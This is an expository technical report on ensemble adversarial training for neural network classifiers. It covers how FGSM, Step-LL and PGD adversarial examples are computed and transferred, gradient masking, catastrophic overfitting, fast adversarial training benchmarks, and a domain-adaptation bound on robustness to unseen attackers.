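# Ensemble adversarial training: learning from adversarial examples made on several models, with its use on tabular security data

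## Adversarial examples, transfer between models, and adversarial training

Ensemble adversarial training is a method for making a neural network classifier harder to fool with deliberately altered inputs. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues proposed it for image classifiers in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017). They trained one network on both ordinary and altered images, and computed some of the altered images on other networks that were already trained. They aimed to protect against an attacker who cannot see inside the target network and therefore prepares the altered inputs on a substitute. Researchers have since tried the idea on security data such as network traffic records.

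### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed, within stated limits, so that a classifier gets it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They could make every network they studied misclassify images it had previously classified correctly, using changes so slight that a person would struggle to see them. The attack happens after training, when the classifier is in use. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, call this evasion, as distinct from poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data.

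The perturbation budget, written ε, limits how much an attacker may change an input. Most image work measures the change in the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single feature. With pixel values from 0 to 255 and ε = 8, an attacker may change every pixel by up to 8 levels. Typical budgets are 16 out of 256 levels for ImageNet (a large collection of labelled photographs) and 0.3 for MNIST (handwritten digits), with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Changes of 0.3 on MNIST are visible, but people can still read the digits.

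In a linear classifier, small changes to several features can add up to a different prediction. For example, a classifier with four features and weights w = (2, −1, 3, −2) assigns an input x to class A if the score w·x is positive and to class B if it is negative. The input x = (0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.6) scores 1.0 − 0.5 + 1.2 − 1.2 = 0.5, so it belongs to class A. An attacker who can change each feature by at most ε = 0.1 lowers the features with positive weights by 0.1 and raises those with negative weights by 0.1. The result, (0.4, 0.6, 0.3, 0.7), scores −0.3 and is assigned to class B. Each feature changes by only 0.1, but all four changes lower the score, by a total of 0.1 × (2 + 1 + 3 + 2) = 0.8.

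Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explain in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* why small changes to many features can greatly alter a linear model's score. If an attacker changes each of n features by ε in the direction that moves the score the desired way, and the weights have average size m, the score shifts by εmn. The shift therefore grows with the number of features even when ε stays fixed. With ε = 0.1 and an average weight of 2, the score shifts by 0.8 for four features and by 156.8 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit. In their test, this attack with ε = 0.25 raised the error rate of a logistic regression model that told 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%. Random noise does far less harm because its effects on the score mostly cancel out. Szegedy and colleagues added so much noise that the digits were hardly readable, and classification was still correct about half the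 time.

### How attackers compute the examples

A neural network is not linear, but its gradient gives a linear approximation near any one input. Write h for the model, y for the correct label and L(h(x), y) for the loss, the number that training tries to make small. The gradient of the loss with respect to x shows which way to push each feature to make the loss grow. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, pushes every feature by the full budget in that direction:

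$$x^{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(h(x), y)\big)$$

This is exactly the calculation above for a linear classifier, and an approximation of it for a deep network. The approximation is often good enough. With ε = 0.25, it raised the error rate of a deep network trained on MNIST to 89.4%.

The single-step least-likely-class method (Step-LL) moves towards a chosen wrong answer instead of away from the right one. Let y_LL be the class to which the model gives its lowest score for x. Then

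$$x^{\text{adv}} = x - \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(h(x), y_{LL})\big)$$

The sign is now negative because the attacker wants to lower the loss for a wrong label. The choice of target comes from *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016). ImageNet has many closely related classes, so an attack that only raises the loss may only change the prediction from one breed of sled dog to another. Targeting the least likely class produces more serious mistakes, such as classifying a dog as an aeroplane. Step-LL also has an advantage for training, because it does not use the true label. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) found that networks trained on FGSM examples sometimes scored higher on attacked images than on clean ones. FGSM uses the true label to compute the perturbation, so the network can learn to infer the label from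 the perturbation.

Both methods compute a single gradient. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and computes a new gradient at each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(h(x^{t}), y))\big)$$

The projection Π moves any feature that has changed by more than ε back to within ε of its original value. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started PGD from a random point inside the budget. For training on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, they used seven steps of size 2 and a budget of 8. Multi-step attacks usually cause more errors than single-step ones in the model used to compute them, but Kurakin and colleagues observed that they transfer to other models less often.

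### What the attacker knows

All three formulas need the gradient of some model, so the attack depends on which model's gradients the attacker can compute. Tramèr and colleagues formally define the levels of access. A white-box attacker knows everything about the target, including its training data, random seed and final weights, and can run PGD on it directly. A black-box attacker doesn't have the weights but can work around this in two ways.

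In a transfer attack, the attacker trains a local model for the same task, computes adversarial examples on it, and sends them to the target. Under the definition, the attacker knows the target's architecture and training procedure, including any defence, and for ensemble adversarial training also knows the architectures of the additional models. In a query-based attack, the attacker submits inputs to the target and observes the outputs. If the target returns a score for each class, the attacker can estimate the gradient by making small changes to the input. If it returns only labels, the attacker can still use them to train a better local model. Some reviews, including that of Xu and colleagues, describe black-box attacks only in terms of queries, but ensemble adversarial training is a defence against transfer attacks.

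### Why examples made on one model fool another

Transfer is common but far from certain, and the rate depends on how the attacker makes the examples. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change that would fool a network. A somewhat larger MNIST network misclassified 6.6% of the examples they made on a small one, while larger random noise caused no errors. Attacks that use the full allowed perturbation transfer more often. Tramèr and colleagues applied Step-LL with ε = 16/256 to Inception v4, an ImageNet network, and tested the images on the related Inception v3. The error rate was 43.8%, compared with 22.0% on clean images and 69.6% when they attacked v3 directly.

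The linear picture offers one explanation of why adversarial examples transfer. Suppose a second classifier has learned the weights (1.5, −1.2, 2.5, −1) from similar data. It gives the original input from the example above a score of 0.55 and the altered one −0.07. The attack succeeds, although the attacker never saw these weights, because their signs match those of the first classifier's weights. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks trained on the same task resemble the same linear classifier and are therefore vulnerable to changes in the same directions. They found that when a deep network and a simple linear one both misclassified an example, the two models chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. A much less linear network agreed with the deep one in only 54.3% of such cases.

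Measurements of decision boundaries, the surfaces where a model's answer changes, fit this account. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) started from MNIST test images and moved in an adversarial direction until the model's answer changed. The average distance was 1.64, and a second network's boundary was only 0.32 away from the first, so an attacker who overshoots slightly crosses both. The gap grew to 0.63 when the second network was adversarially trained, which is still small compared with the paper's perturbations of size 5. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) also reports closely aligned boundaries across several architectures on ImageNet.

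*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that separately trained models draw similar boundaries because of the data. Images contain patterns that predict the label well but that a small perturbation can reverse, and any model trained for accuracy will learn them. In one experiment, the researchers perturbed each training image until a standard network assigned it a different class, then relabelled it with that class. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled. A new network trained on it still reached good accuracy on the original, unmodified test set, so the perturbations must have carried real information about the classes. The researchers do not claim that every adversarial example works this way, and they cite one construction that does not.

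Why adversarial examples transfer between models is still an open question. *Security and Privacy for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey, describes the fundamental reasons as poorly understood, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still refers to "some attempts to explain the phenomenon" of adversarial examples itself. Transfer can also fail. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues built a variant of MNIST on which examples do not transfer between linear and quadratic models, although both are easy to fool directly. A defence might therefore make a model resist transferred examples without achieving the much harder goal of resisting white-box attacks.

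### Adversarial training

The obvious response is to put adversarial examples, with their correct labels, into the training data. Mądry and colleagues state the goal as a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(h_\theta(x+\delta),\, y)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the weights and δ for the perturbation. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the perturbation within the budget that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is the defender's problem of choosing weights that make the average of those worst losses small. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so in practice each training step runs an attack on the current weights and then updates the weights on the result. Mądry and colleagues argued that PGD comes close to the true maximum, because the losses it reached clustered tightly when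 they restarted it 100,000 times on individual images. They conceded that this cannot rule out a rare, much worse perturbation that gradient methods do not find. FGSM and Step-LL approximate the maximum with much less computation, but a network can learn to keep its loss on their examples low by making its own gradient misleading.

The min-max formula includes a clean input only when δ is zero. Earlier versions of adversarial training mixed clean and adversarial inputs. Szegedy and colleagues kept a changing pool of adversarial examples alongside the original training set. Goodfellow and colleagues gave the clean and adversarial losses equal weight, and reported that this first guess worked well enough that they did not try other weights. Kurakin and colleagues replaced 16 of the 32 images in each batch with adversarial examples. The right share of adversarial examples has to be found by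 experiment.

In Goodfellow and colleagues' tests on MNIST, training on the mixture reduced the error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Examples transferred from the undefended network caused slightly more errors, at 19.6%, which is surprising because a white-box attacker has more information about the model under attack.

Clean accuracy is the share of right answers on unaltered inputs, and robust accuracy is the share on inputs altered by a specified attack within a specified budget. The CIFAR10 network of Mądry and colleagues, trained with PGD, had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. At ε = 8, its robust accuracy was 45.8% under white-box PGD with 20 steps. It was 64.2% on seven-step PGD examples transferred from an independently trained copy of the network, and 86.0% when the copy was trained only on clean images. A transfer result is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the source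 model, because an undefended source can make a defence look almost perfect.

### Three uses of one name

Papers use the term "ensemble adversarial training" for three different procedures. From here on, this report uses it only in the sense of Tramèr and colleagues, where the ensemble is a set of source models that supplies adversarial examples for training a single network. After training, only that network makes predictions.

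Other papers use "ensemble adversarial training" to mean training several models together that vote on each prediction. A voting ensemble has to run all its members for each prediction, and its robustness depends on whether one perturbation can fool most of them. Voting alone gives little protection. When Goodfellow and colleagues averaged twelve MNIST networks, trained in the ordinary way from different random seeds, the ensemble had an error rate of 91.1% under an attack on the whole group and 87.9% under an attack computed on one member.

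"Ensemble adversarial training" can also mean training one model on examples from several attack algorithms, such as FGSM and PGD. "Multi-attack adversarial training" is a clearer name. The attack algorithms vary, but every example may still be made on the model being trained. Mądry and colleagues regard training against multiple adversaries as a more exhaustive approximation of the inner maximum. A defence can combine any of these procedures, so readers can't tell from the name alone which one an experiment tested.

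### Tabular security data

Most of the evidence so far concerns images, where every feature is a pixel value on the same scale. Security systems often work on tables. A network-flow record, for example, is one row that summarises an exchange between two computers. It might list the protocol as TCP, the destination port as 443 and the duration as 2.1 seconds, with 14 packets (1,832 bytes) sent and 11 packets (9,460 bytes) received. An intrusion detector labels the row benign or malicious. Malware detectors and fraud detectors do the same with rows that describe a program or a payment. The columns mix categories, counts and measurements in different units, so a single ε has no natural meaning across them, and an altered row must still describe something that could exist.

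Transfer also matters for tabular security data, including transfer between different kinds of model, because decision trees are common in this field. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020), a survey, reports that adversarial examples transfer between linear models, support vector machines and decision trees, while neural networks are somewhat more resistant to examples made on other kinds of model. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues repeated their boundary measurements on DREBIN, a collection of Android apps in which each column records whether an app has a given property. They kept 1,000 of roughly 500,000 columns and again found that the boundaries of different models lay close together. However, for these measurements they let the yes-or-no columns take fractional values, which no real app can have.

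## How the method works and what it was meant to repair

Kurakin and colleagues trained an Inception v3 network for ImageNet on Step-LL examples and found that it resisted single-step attacks well. Because multi-step attacks transfer poorly, they expected the network to resist attacks prepared on other models too. Tramèr and colleagues found otherwise. Step-LL examples made on Inception v4 caused an error rate of 36.3% in the defended network, while examples made on the defended network itself caused only 26.6%. The attack worked better without access to the defended network's weights, which suggests that the network's own gradient had become a poor guide to its weaknesses. Researchers call this gradient masking.

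### How a network can lower its loss without becoming robust

Single-step adversarial training replaces the inner maximum of the min-max formula with the loss at the one point that the attack finds. A robust network keeps this loss low because no perturbation within the budget does any harm:

$$L(h(x^{\text{adv}}), y) \approx \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(h(x+\delta), y) \approx 0$$

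A network can also keep it low by making the attack miss:

$$L(h(x^{\text{adv}}), y) \ll \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(h(x+\delta), y)$$

Tramèr and colleagues call this kind of solution a degenerate minimum. Harmful perturbations still exist, but the loss surface curves so sharply near the image that the gradient there points away from them. Training minimises only the loss at x^adv, which can be equally low for both networks. The researchers compare this to reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its formal objective by behaving in ways its designer did not want.

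An example with a single feature shows how FGSM can miss a point with high loss. Suppose x = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, and the loss is 0.1 at 0.4 but 3.0 at 0.6. If a small dent in the loss surface at 0.5 makes the loss rise slightly towards the left, FGSM moves to 0.4, where the loss is only 0.1. An attacker who first moves to 0.55, outside the dent, sees the loss rising towards the right and can use the remaining 0.05 to reach 0.6.

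To test whether real networks behave like this, Tramèr and colleagues compared the loss that Step-LL reached on 1,000 test images with the highest loss that a multi-step attack found. On average, Step-LL reached 19% of that highest loss on an ordinary Inception v3 and 7% on the adversarially trained one. (The paper's "within 19%" means this share, since the lower figure is for the network on which Step-LL is weaker.) On Inception ResNet v2, a larger ImageNet network, adversarial training lowered the share from 17% to 8%. The multi-step attack may miss the true maximum, so the real shares could be lower.

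Other measurements on Inception v3 support this. The cosine similarity between single-step and multi-step perturbations, which would be 1 if they pointed the same way, fell from 0.13 to 0.02 after adversarial training. The average gradient was larger after training (0.17 against 0.10), so a flat surface does not explain why the attack weakened. Examples made on the adversarially trained network were also weaker against other networks, causing 31.1% errors in an undefended Inception v4, compared with 39.2% for examples made on the ordinary Inception v3. This suggests that the network had not simply learned to recognise Step-LL perturbations, because examples made on it should then have stayed just as harmful to other networks.

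### A random step before the attack

If the misleading curvature lies close to the image, an attacker can step away from it before computing the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues built an attack on this idea and called it R+Step-LL:

$$x' = x + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\big(\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big), \qquad x^{\text{adv}} = x' - (\varepsilon - \alpha) \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_{x'} L(h(x'), y_{LL})\big)$$

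The attacker first moves every pixel up or down by α at random, then uses the rest of the perturbation budget ε for an ordinary Step-LL step. With ε = 16/256 and α = ε/2, the random move uses half the budget. The attack still computes only one gradient.

The random step raised the white-box error rate of the adversarially trained Inception v3 from 26.6% to 64.8%, but that of the ordinary network only from 69.6% to 80.0%. Replacing the random step with a second gradient step raised the ordinary network's error rate further, to 86.3%, but lowered the adversarially trained network's to 58.3%. For the adversarially trained network, the gradient at the image was therefore less useful to the attacker than a random direction.

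The researchers also counted the independent directions that led to an error. For each of 500 correctly classified images, they searched for up to 100 perturbations at right angles to one another, each aligned with the gradient and able to fool the network. The ordinary Inception v3 had more than 50 such directions for 30% of the images. For the adversarially trained network, with a budget of 10 levels or more, the search found none for about 80% of the images and at least 90 for most of the others. The search relies on the gradient, so an image for which it found none may still be vulnerable.

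The fault also appeared on MNIST, with exceptions that support the explanation. In two convolutional networks, FGSM reached 17% and 25% of the best loss before adversarial training and 0% after it. In a fully connected network that stayed close to linear, the share fell from 49% to 16%. In another network, it remained at 8% after adversarial training because randomly removing input pixels during training varied the perturbations. Without that removal, the share fell to 1%.

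Vivek and Babu (2020), in *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training*, tracked the fault as they trained a wide residual network on CIFAR10 with FGSM examples. After 4,000 training iterations, FGSM and PGD raised the loss by similar amounts. The network's outputs on single-step and multi-step examples began to diverge after about 8,000 iterations, and by 60,000 iterations, PGD raised the loss far more than FGSM did. This gap did not appear when they trained the same kind of network on PGD examples.

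### The training procedure

The network can reach the degenerate minimum because its weights determine both the predictions and the attack. Ensemble adversarial training takes part of the attack out of its control. Some adversarial examples come from static source models, and no change to the network in training can make those examples weaker. Because adversarial examples transfer, they are still useful for training. The procedure of Tramèr and colleagues runs as follows:

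1. Train one or more source models on clean images in the ordinary way, or download them, and fix their weights.
2. Draw a batch of clean images with their labels.
3. Choose one source at random from a pool that contains the static source models and the network in training.
4. Compute Step-LL examples on the chosen source for half of the images, and put them in the place of the originals with the correct labels.
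5. Update the weights of the network in training on the mixed batch.
6. Return to step 2 and choose a source again.

In a batch of 16 images, for instance, 8 stay clean. If the defender randomly picks a static ResNet, the defender uses its gradient to compute the perturbations for the other 8, then updates the Inception network on all 16.

Over many batches, half of the training data are clean images and half are adversarial examples, drawn equally from the network being trained and each static source model. With two static models, 16.7% of the training data are examples made on the network itself and 33.3% are examples made on the static models. With three, the figures are 12.5% and 37.5%. Adding source models therefore changes where the adversarial examples come from but not how many there are.

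Tramèr and colleagues trained Inception v3 with each of these mixtures. The smaller mixture used an ordinary Inception v3 and a 50-layer ResNet as static source models, and the larger one added an Inception ResNet v2. The numbers in the paper's labels, "ens3" and "ens4", include the network being trained. They also trained an Inception ResNet v2, with an ordinary Inception ResNet v2 and an Inception v3 as static sources.

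The method largely undid the damage to the gradient. Step-LL reached 19% of the best loss on an undefended network, but only 7% after standard single-step adversarial training. Ensemble adversarial training raised this to 13% with two static source models and 18% with three. For Inception ResNet v2, the share rose from 8% to 14%. Two gradient steps also worked better than a random step followed by a gradient step, as they do on an undefended network.

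But an unmasked gradient also helps a white-box attacker. The white-box Step-LL error rate on Inception v3 was 26.6% after standard adversarial training, 30.0% with two static source models and 43.3% with three. Multi-step and random-step attacks with access to the weights caused about as many errors as before. The method improved robustness to transferred examples, though the third static model added little. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that separating the attack from the network in training matters more than using a greater variety of sources. They support their claim of robustness to source models outside the pool with a generalisation bound and tests with held-out models.

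### Cost and speed of training

Every training step needs a forward and a backward pass to update the weights, and single-step adversarial training adds another pair to compute the perturbations. A static source model always gives the same gradient for the same image, so the defender can compute it once and reuse it in every epoch (one pass through the training set). With two static source models, only one batch in three needs a new attack gradient, and with three, only one in four. Once the source models exist, ensemble adversarial training therefore in principle takes less computation per batch than standard single-step adversarial training.

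Tramèr and colleagues did not use this saving. They computed all gradients during training on 50 machines, and had to reduce the batch size to fit every model in memory. Their Inception v3 networks took 280 epochs to train, or 450,000 updates with batches of 16. Kurakin and colleagues had needed 187 epochs, or 150,000 updates with batches of 32. These numbers fit ImageNet's size only if the batch sizes are per machine, since 450,000 × 16 × 50 is 360 million images, or 280 passes through about 1.29 million. Training with the new method therefore took three times as many updates and one and a half times as many images.

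The paper attributes the slower convergence to harder adversarial examples and smaller batches, but does not separate their effects. Inception ResNet v2 took 175 epochs, compared with about 160 for a baseline. This is a much smaller increase than the 50% for Inception v3, so the slowdown is not the same for every model.

### Multi-step training and random starts

A defender can also avoid the degenerate minimum by training on PGD examples, because the shape of the loss surface right next to the image does not determine the whole of a multi-step perturbation. This takes more computation. With seven steps, each update needs eight forward and backward passes, compared with two for single-step training. For *Fast is Better than Free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) ran the original CIFAR10 code of Mądry and colleagues on their own hardware, and training took 4,966 minutes, nearly three and a half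 days.

Another approach keeps the single-step attack and adds a random start. Tramèr and colleagues tried this on MNIST. A network trained on examples from their own random-step attack classified more than 90% of such examples correctly, but only 18.0% under PGD with 20 steps. Wong and colleagues offer an explanation. With α = ε/2, every pixel moves up or down by ε/2 at random, then by another ε/2 along the gradient. The two moves either cancel or add up, so the total change is always 0 or ±ε, and the network never trains on anything in between.

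Wong and colleagues instead drew each pixel's starting change uniformly from −ε to ε, took a gradient step of 1.25ε and clipped the total change to the original range. On CIFAR10 with ε = 8/255, the network reached 83.8% clean accuracy and 46.1% robust accuracy under a PGD attack with 50 steps and ten restarts. Without the random start, clean accuracy was 85.2% and robust accuracy was zero. Training took 12 minutes. PGD training with the same speed-ups took 69 minutes but reached 50.7% robust accuracy, so their figures are less favourable than their description of the method as being as effective as PGD training.

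### Catastrophic overfitting

The random start is also sensitive to step size. When Wong and colleagues lengthened the gradient step from 1.25ε to 2ε, robust accuracy was again zero. They found that training in such runs seems to go well until robustness suddenly disappears, and named this catastrophic overfitting. Stopping early preserved some robustness (40.4% for the 2ε step) but left clean accuracy at only 70.9%. *SORA* (2026), a paper on fast adversarial training, reports that robustness to PGD typically falls to zero within a few epochs while robustness to FGSM rises rapidly.

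In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) trained a network on CIFAR10 with plain FGSM examples, and its robust accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in one epoch. When he repeated the run with more frequent checkpoints, most of the drop occurred within 100 batches. Robust accuracy fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the FGSM and PGD directions fell from 0.82 to 0.00. After the collapse, accuracy under a weak three-step PGD attack rose to 86%, although ten steps were enough to defeat the network. The collapsed network thus showed the gradient masking that Tramèr and colleagues had measured in finished networks.

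Tramèr and colleagues had shown that a degenerate solution exists and that trained networks resemble it, but Pan's explanation of how a network gets there differs from theirs. He compared the collapsed weights with a running average of the weights over recent updates, which was still robust. Moving in a straight line from the average to the collapsed weights removed 69–77% of the robust accuracy, while the training loss changed by at most 7.5% along the way and was no better at the end. In Pan's runs, the weights seem to have drifted towards the degenerate solution because the training loss hardly changed along the way, rather than because masking lowered it. The measurements cover one network design on CIFAR10, so the same may not hold for ImageNet.

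Some remedies add a penalty to the loss. Vivek and Babu, for example, penalised differences between the network's outputs on single-step and multi-step examples, and reported robustness comparable to that of multi-step training.

### Reusing perturbations from earlier epochs

Transfer can also reduce the computation that multi-step training needs. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples*, observed that a network changes little from one epoch to the next, so an example that fools it in one epoch usually still fools it in the next. Examples transferred better from the three preceding epochs than from networks trained separately in the same way. Their method, ATTA, therefore stores each image's perturbation and uses it as the starting point for the next epoch's attack. The perturbed image stays within ε of the original, but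 the attack grows stronger over the epochs. On CIFAR10, one gradient step per epoch, accumulated over ten epochs, produced the same loss as twelve steps from a fresh start.

Early in training, the weights change quickly and old perturbations become less useful, so ATTA discards them every ten epochs on CIFAR10. Training also usually shifts and flips the images at random, so a stored perturbation no longer lines up with its image. ATTA corrects this by reversing the shift or flip before storing the perturbation. Without this correction, robust accuracy was 42.6% instead of 51.0%. Anyone who precomputes gradients for ensemble adversarial training has the same alignment problem.

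With one gradient step per batch, ATTA reached 51.0% robust accuracy on CIFAR10 under 20-step PGD after 134 minutes of training. PGD training with ten steps reached 47.1% after 2,027 minutes. Reuse explains only part of this fifteenfold difference in training time, because ordinary adversarial training took 435 minutes even when it also used one step per batch. The rest probably comes from a shorter schedule, since Zheng and colleagues trained ATTA for 40 epochs and ran the other methods with their inventors' recommended settings.

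ATTA and ensemble adversarial training both rely on transfer, but they protect against different attackers. ATTA reuses perturbations made on an earlier state of the same network and adapts them to the current weights with each new gradient step. It is meant to provide white-box robustness with less computation. Ensemble adversarial training uses static source models, which do not adapt to the network being trained. Tramèr and colleagues used them to prepare the network for attacks made on other models.

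### The standard remedy today

Multi-step training with PGD is still the de facto standard for adversarial training, according to *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026), which uses it as the reference for more than twenty methods. Pan and Yao trained all methods with the same network and schedule on each data set and allowed no extra data. They measured robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 with AutoAttack, a fixed suite of strong attacks that needs no tuning. The table gives their results for four methods on CIFAR10 and Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

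| Training method | Robust accuracy, CIFAR10 | Training time, CIFAR10 | Robust accuracy, Tiny-ImageNet | Memory, Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.5% | 117 min | 19.8% | 4.6 GB |
| LIET (single-step, 2025) | 50.0% | 43 min | 19.9% | 4.6 GB |
| FGSM-PGI (single-step, reuses perturbations) | 49.9% | 44 min | 19.6% | 18.6 GB |
| FGSM with random start | 43.1% | 32 min | 16.3% | 4.6 GB |

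The best single-step methods now come close to multi-step training in less than half the time. Single-step training with a simple random start does not come close, and its robust accuracy on CIFAR10 varied between runs with a standard deviation of 5.3 points. ATTA was not tested, but FGSM-PGI, which uses a similar idea, needs four times as much memory as PGD on Tiny-ImageNet, probably because it keeps past perturbations. Averaging the weights during training matters as much as the choice of attack. PGD training without it reached only 44.3% on CIFAR10.

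Pan has since reported a single-step method that resets the weights to their running average whenever robustness on validation images drops sharply. It matched PGD training on CIFAR10 (50.45% against 50.49%) and slightly exceeded it on two harder data sets. None of its four CIFAR10 runs collapsed, but Pan calculates that with so few runs, the true collapse rate could be as high as 53%. Pan is also an author of the benchmark and of LIET, so much of the recent evidence for single-step training comes from one group.

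The benchmark does not include ensemble adversarial training, and it attacks each trained network directly, without examples transferred from other models. Wong and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues also used a smaller perturbation budget in their main ImageNet comparisons, ε = 2/255, about an eighth of the 16/256 that Tramèr and colleagues allowed. The recent results therefore establish PGD training as the standard for white-box robustness at small budgets, but they do not show whether it or ensemble adversarial training is more robust to transferred examples. Tramèr and colleagues cite one study that compared the two under black-box attacks, on MNIST and CIFAR10, and found that ensemble adversarial training was often more robust.

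## What the theory promises about unseen attackers

The defender trains on adversarial examples from two or three static source models, but an attacker may use any other model. Tramèr and colleagues wanted a guarantee that robustness to the training examples carries over to examples made on other models. They took one from domain adaptation, the study of models trained on one kind of data and used on another, such as a speech recogniser trained on one group of speakers and used by a different group.

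### Attackers as distributions

In domain adaptation, the training data come from one or more source distributions and the test data from a target distribution. Tramèr and colleagues treat each attacker as such a distribution. Each example from the distribution $\mathcal{A}_i$ is an adversarial example computed on source model i from a random clean image, paired with that image's correct label. A future attacker with some other model or method defines the target distribution $\mathcal{A}^*$. According to their informal theorem, a network that resists the attackers used in training has bounded error against the future one, as long as the future attacker is not "much stronger" on average.

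They derive the formal version, Theorem 5 of their paper, from a bound that Zhang, Zhang and Ye proved in *Generalization Bounds for Domain Adaptation* (2013). Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the set of all networks that one architecture can produce. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training data, every network h in $\mathcal{H}$ satisfies

$$R(h, \mathcal{A}^*) \;\le\; \hat{R}(h, \mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}) + \text{disc}_{\mathcal{H}}(\mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}, \mathcal{A}^*) + 2R_N(\mathcal{H}) + O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{N}}\right)$$

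The paper writes ε for the probability of failure as well as for the perturbation budget, so δ replaces it here.

The left side is the average loss against the future attacker. The first term on the right, the empirical risk, is the average loss on the N training examples, with N/k coming from each of the k static source models. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, both quantities are error rates.

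The second term, the discrepancy, measures how different the future attacker is from those used in training:

$$\text{disc}_{\mathcal{H}}(\mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}, \mathcal{A}^*) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\; \sup_{h_1, h_2 \in \mathcal{H}} \Big|\Pr_{\mathcal{A}_i}[h_1(x) = h_2(x)] - \Pr_{\mathcal{A}^*}[h_1(x) = h_2(x)]\Big|$$

For each source model, one finds the two networks whose rate of agreement changes most between that source's examples and the future attacker's. The distance is the average of these changes over the sources. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh introduced it in *Domain Adaptation* (2009) because simpler distances can be large even when adaptation is easy. Their distance counts a difference between two distributions only if it changes how often some pair of classifiers in the class agrees.

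$R_N(\mathcal{H})$ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well networks in the class can fit random noise. It shrinks to zero as N grows, but at any given N it is large for an architecture that can fit random labels on the whole training set, and this alone can make the bound useless. The last term accounts for the chance of drawing an unrepresentative training set and is tiny in practice. With the constants of Zhang and colleagues, one million examples and δ = 0.05, it is about 0.12 percentage points.

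Suppose two classifiers give the same answer on 90% of one training attacker's examples and 80% of a second's, but on only 60% of a new attacker's. Their agreement rate falls by 0.30 and 0.20, which average 0.25. If no other pair of classifiers has a larger average change, the discrepancy is 0.25, and a network with a 5% error rate in training may have an error rate of up to 30% against the new attacker, before the last two terms are added. Any pair with a larger average change would raise the discrepancy, so agreement rates measured on a few networks can only give a lower limit for it.

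The paper bounds the absolute difference between the two risks, so an attacker far weaker than those used in training also has a large discrepancy, even though he is harmless. "Not too different" would therefore describe the formal theorem better than "not much stronger".

### A missing condition

The theorem needs an assumption that the paper does not state. The original bound of Zhang and colleagues uses a different distance, which compares the average loss of a single classifier under the two distributions and therefore depends on the correct labels. The discrepancy compares classifiers only with one another. Zhang and colleagues show that replacing their distance with the discrepancy adds a term for any difference between the correct labels in the two domains, and that the derivation works only if the class of classifiers contains the function that assigns the correct labels.

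The extra term should be zero here, because a small perturbation does not change what an image shows. The other requirement is more serious. If the class contains just one classifier, that classifier always agrees with itself, so the discrepancy is zero for every attacker. With enough data, the theorem would then imply that the classifier has the same error rate on all attacks, which is false. Mansour and colleagues avoid this problem by including terms in their bound for the errors of the best classifiers in the class and for the disagreement between them. The theorem of Tramèr and colleagues has no such terms, so it holds only if some setting of the weights classifies the adversarial examples correctly.

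If such a perfect network exists, agreement with it is the same as accuracy. The two classifiers in the example could then be the perfect network and one with error rates of 10% and 20% against the training attackers and 40% against the new one. The second classifier's average training error is 15%, and adding the discrepancy of 0.25 gives exactly 40%, its error rate against the new attacker.

This reading also shows how loose the bound is for real networks. The discrepancy takes the worst pair in the whole class, which includes the attacker's source model if it has the same architecture as the defended network. Suppose the defender trains an Inception v3 on Step-LL examples from Inception v4, and the attacker uses an ordinary v3, whose own error rates on the two kinds of example were 43.8% and 69.6%. The discrepancy is then at least 0.258, so the theorem allows an error rate of 25.8% even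 for a network that made no mistakes in training. Multi-step attacks would widen the gap, since they transfer less often. The defended network may do much better than the theorem guarantees.

### The attacker the defender has not met

In ordinary domain adaptation, the learner can at least estimate the discrepancy. Mansour and colleagues assume that the learner has unlabelled examples from the target distribution, and prove that the discrepancy between two finite samples approaches the true value as the samples grow. But the defender has no examples from an attacker who has not struck yet. The bound of Zhang and colleagues uses a distance that also needs target labels, and *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) calls the bound quite uninformative in practice when those labels are missing. More training data does not help either, because the discrepancy does not shrink as N grows.

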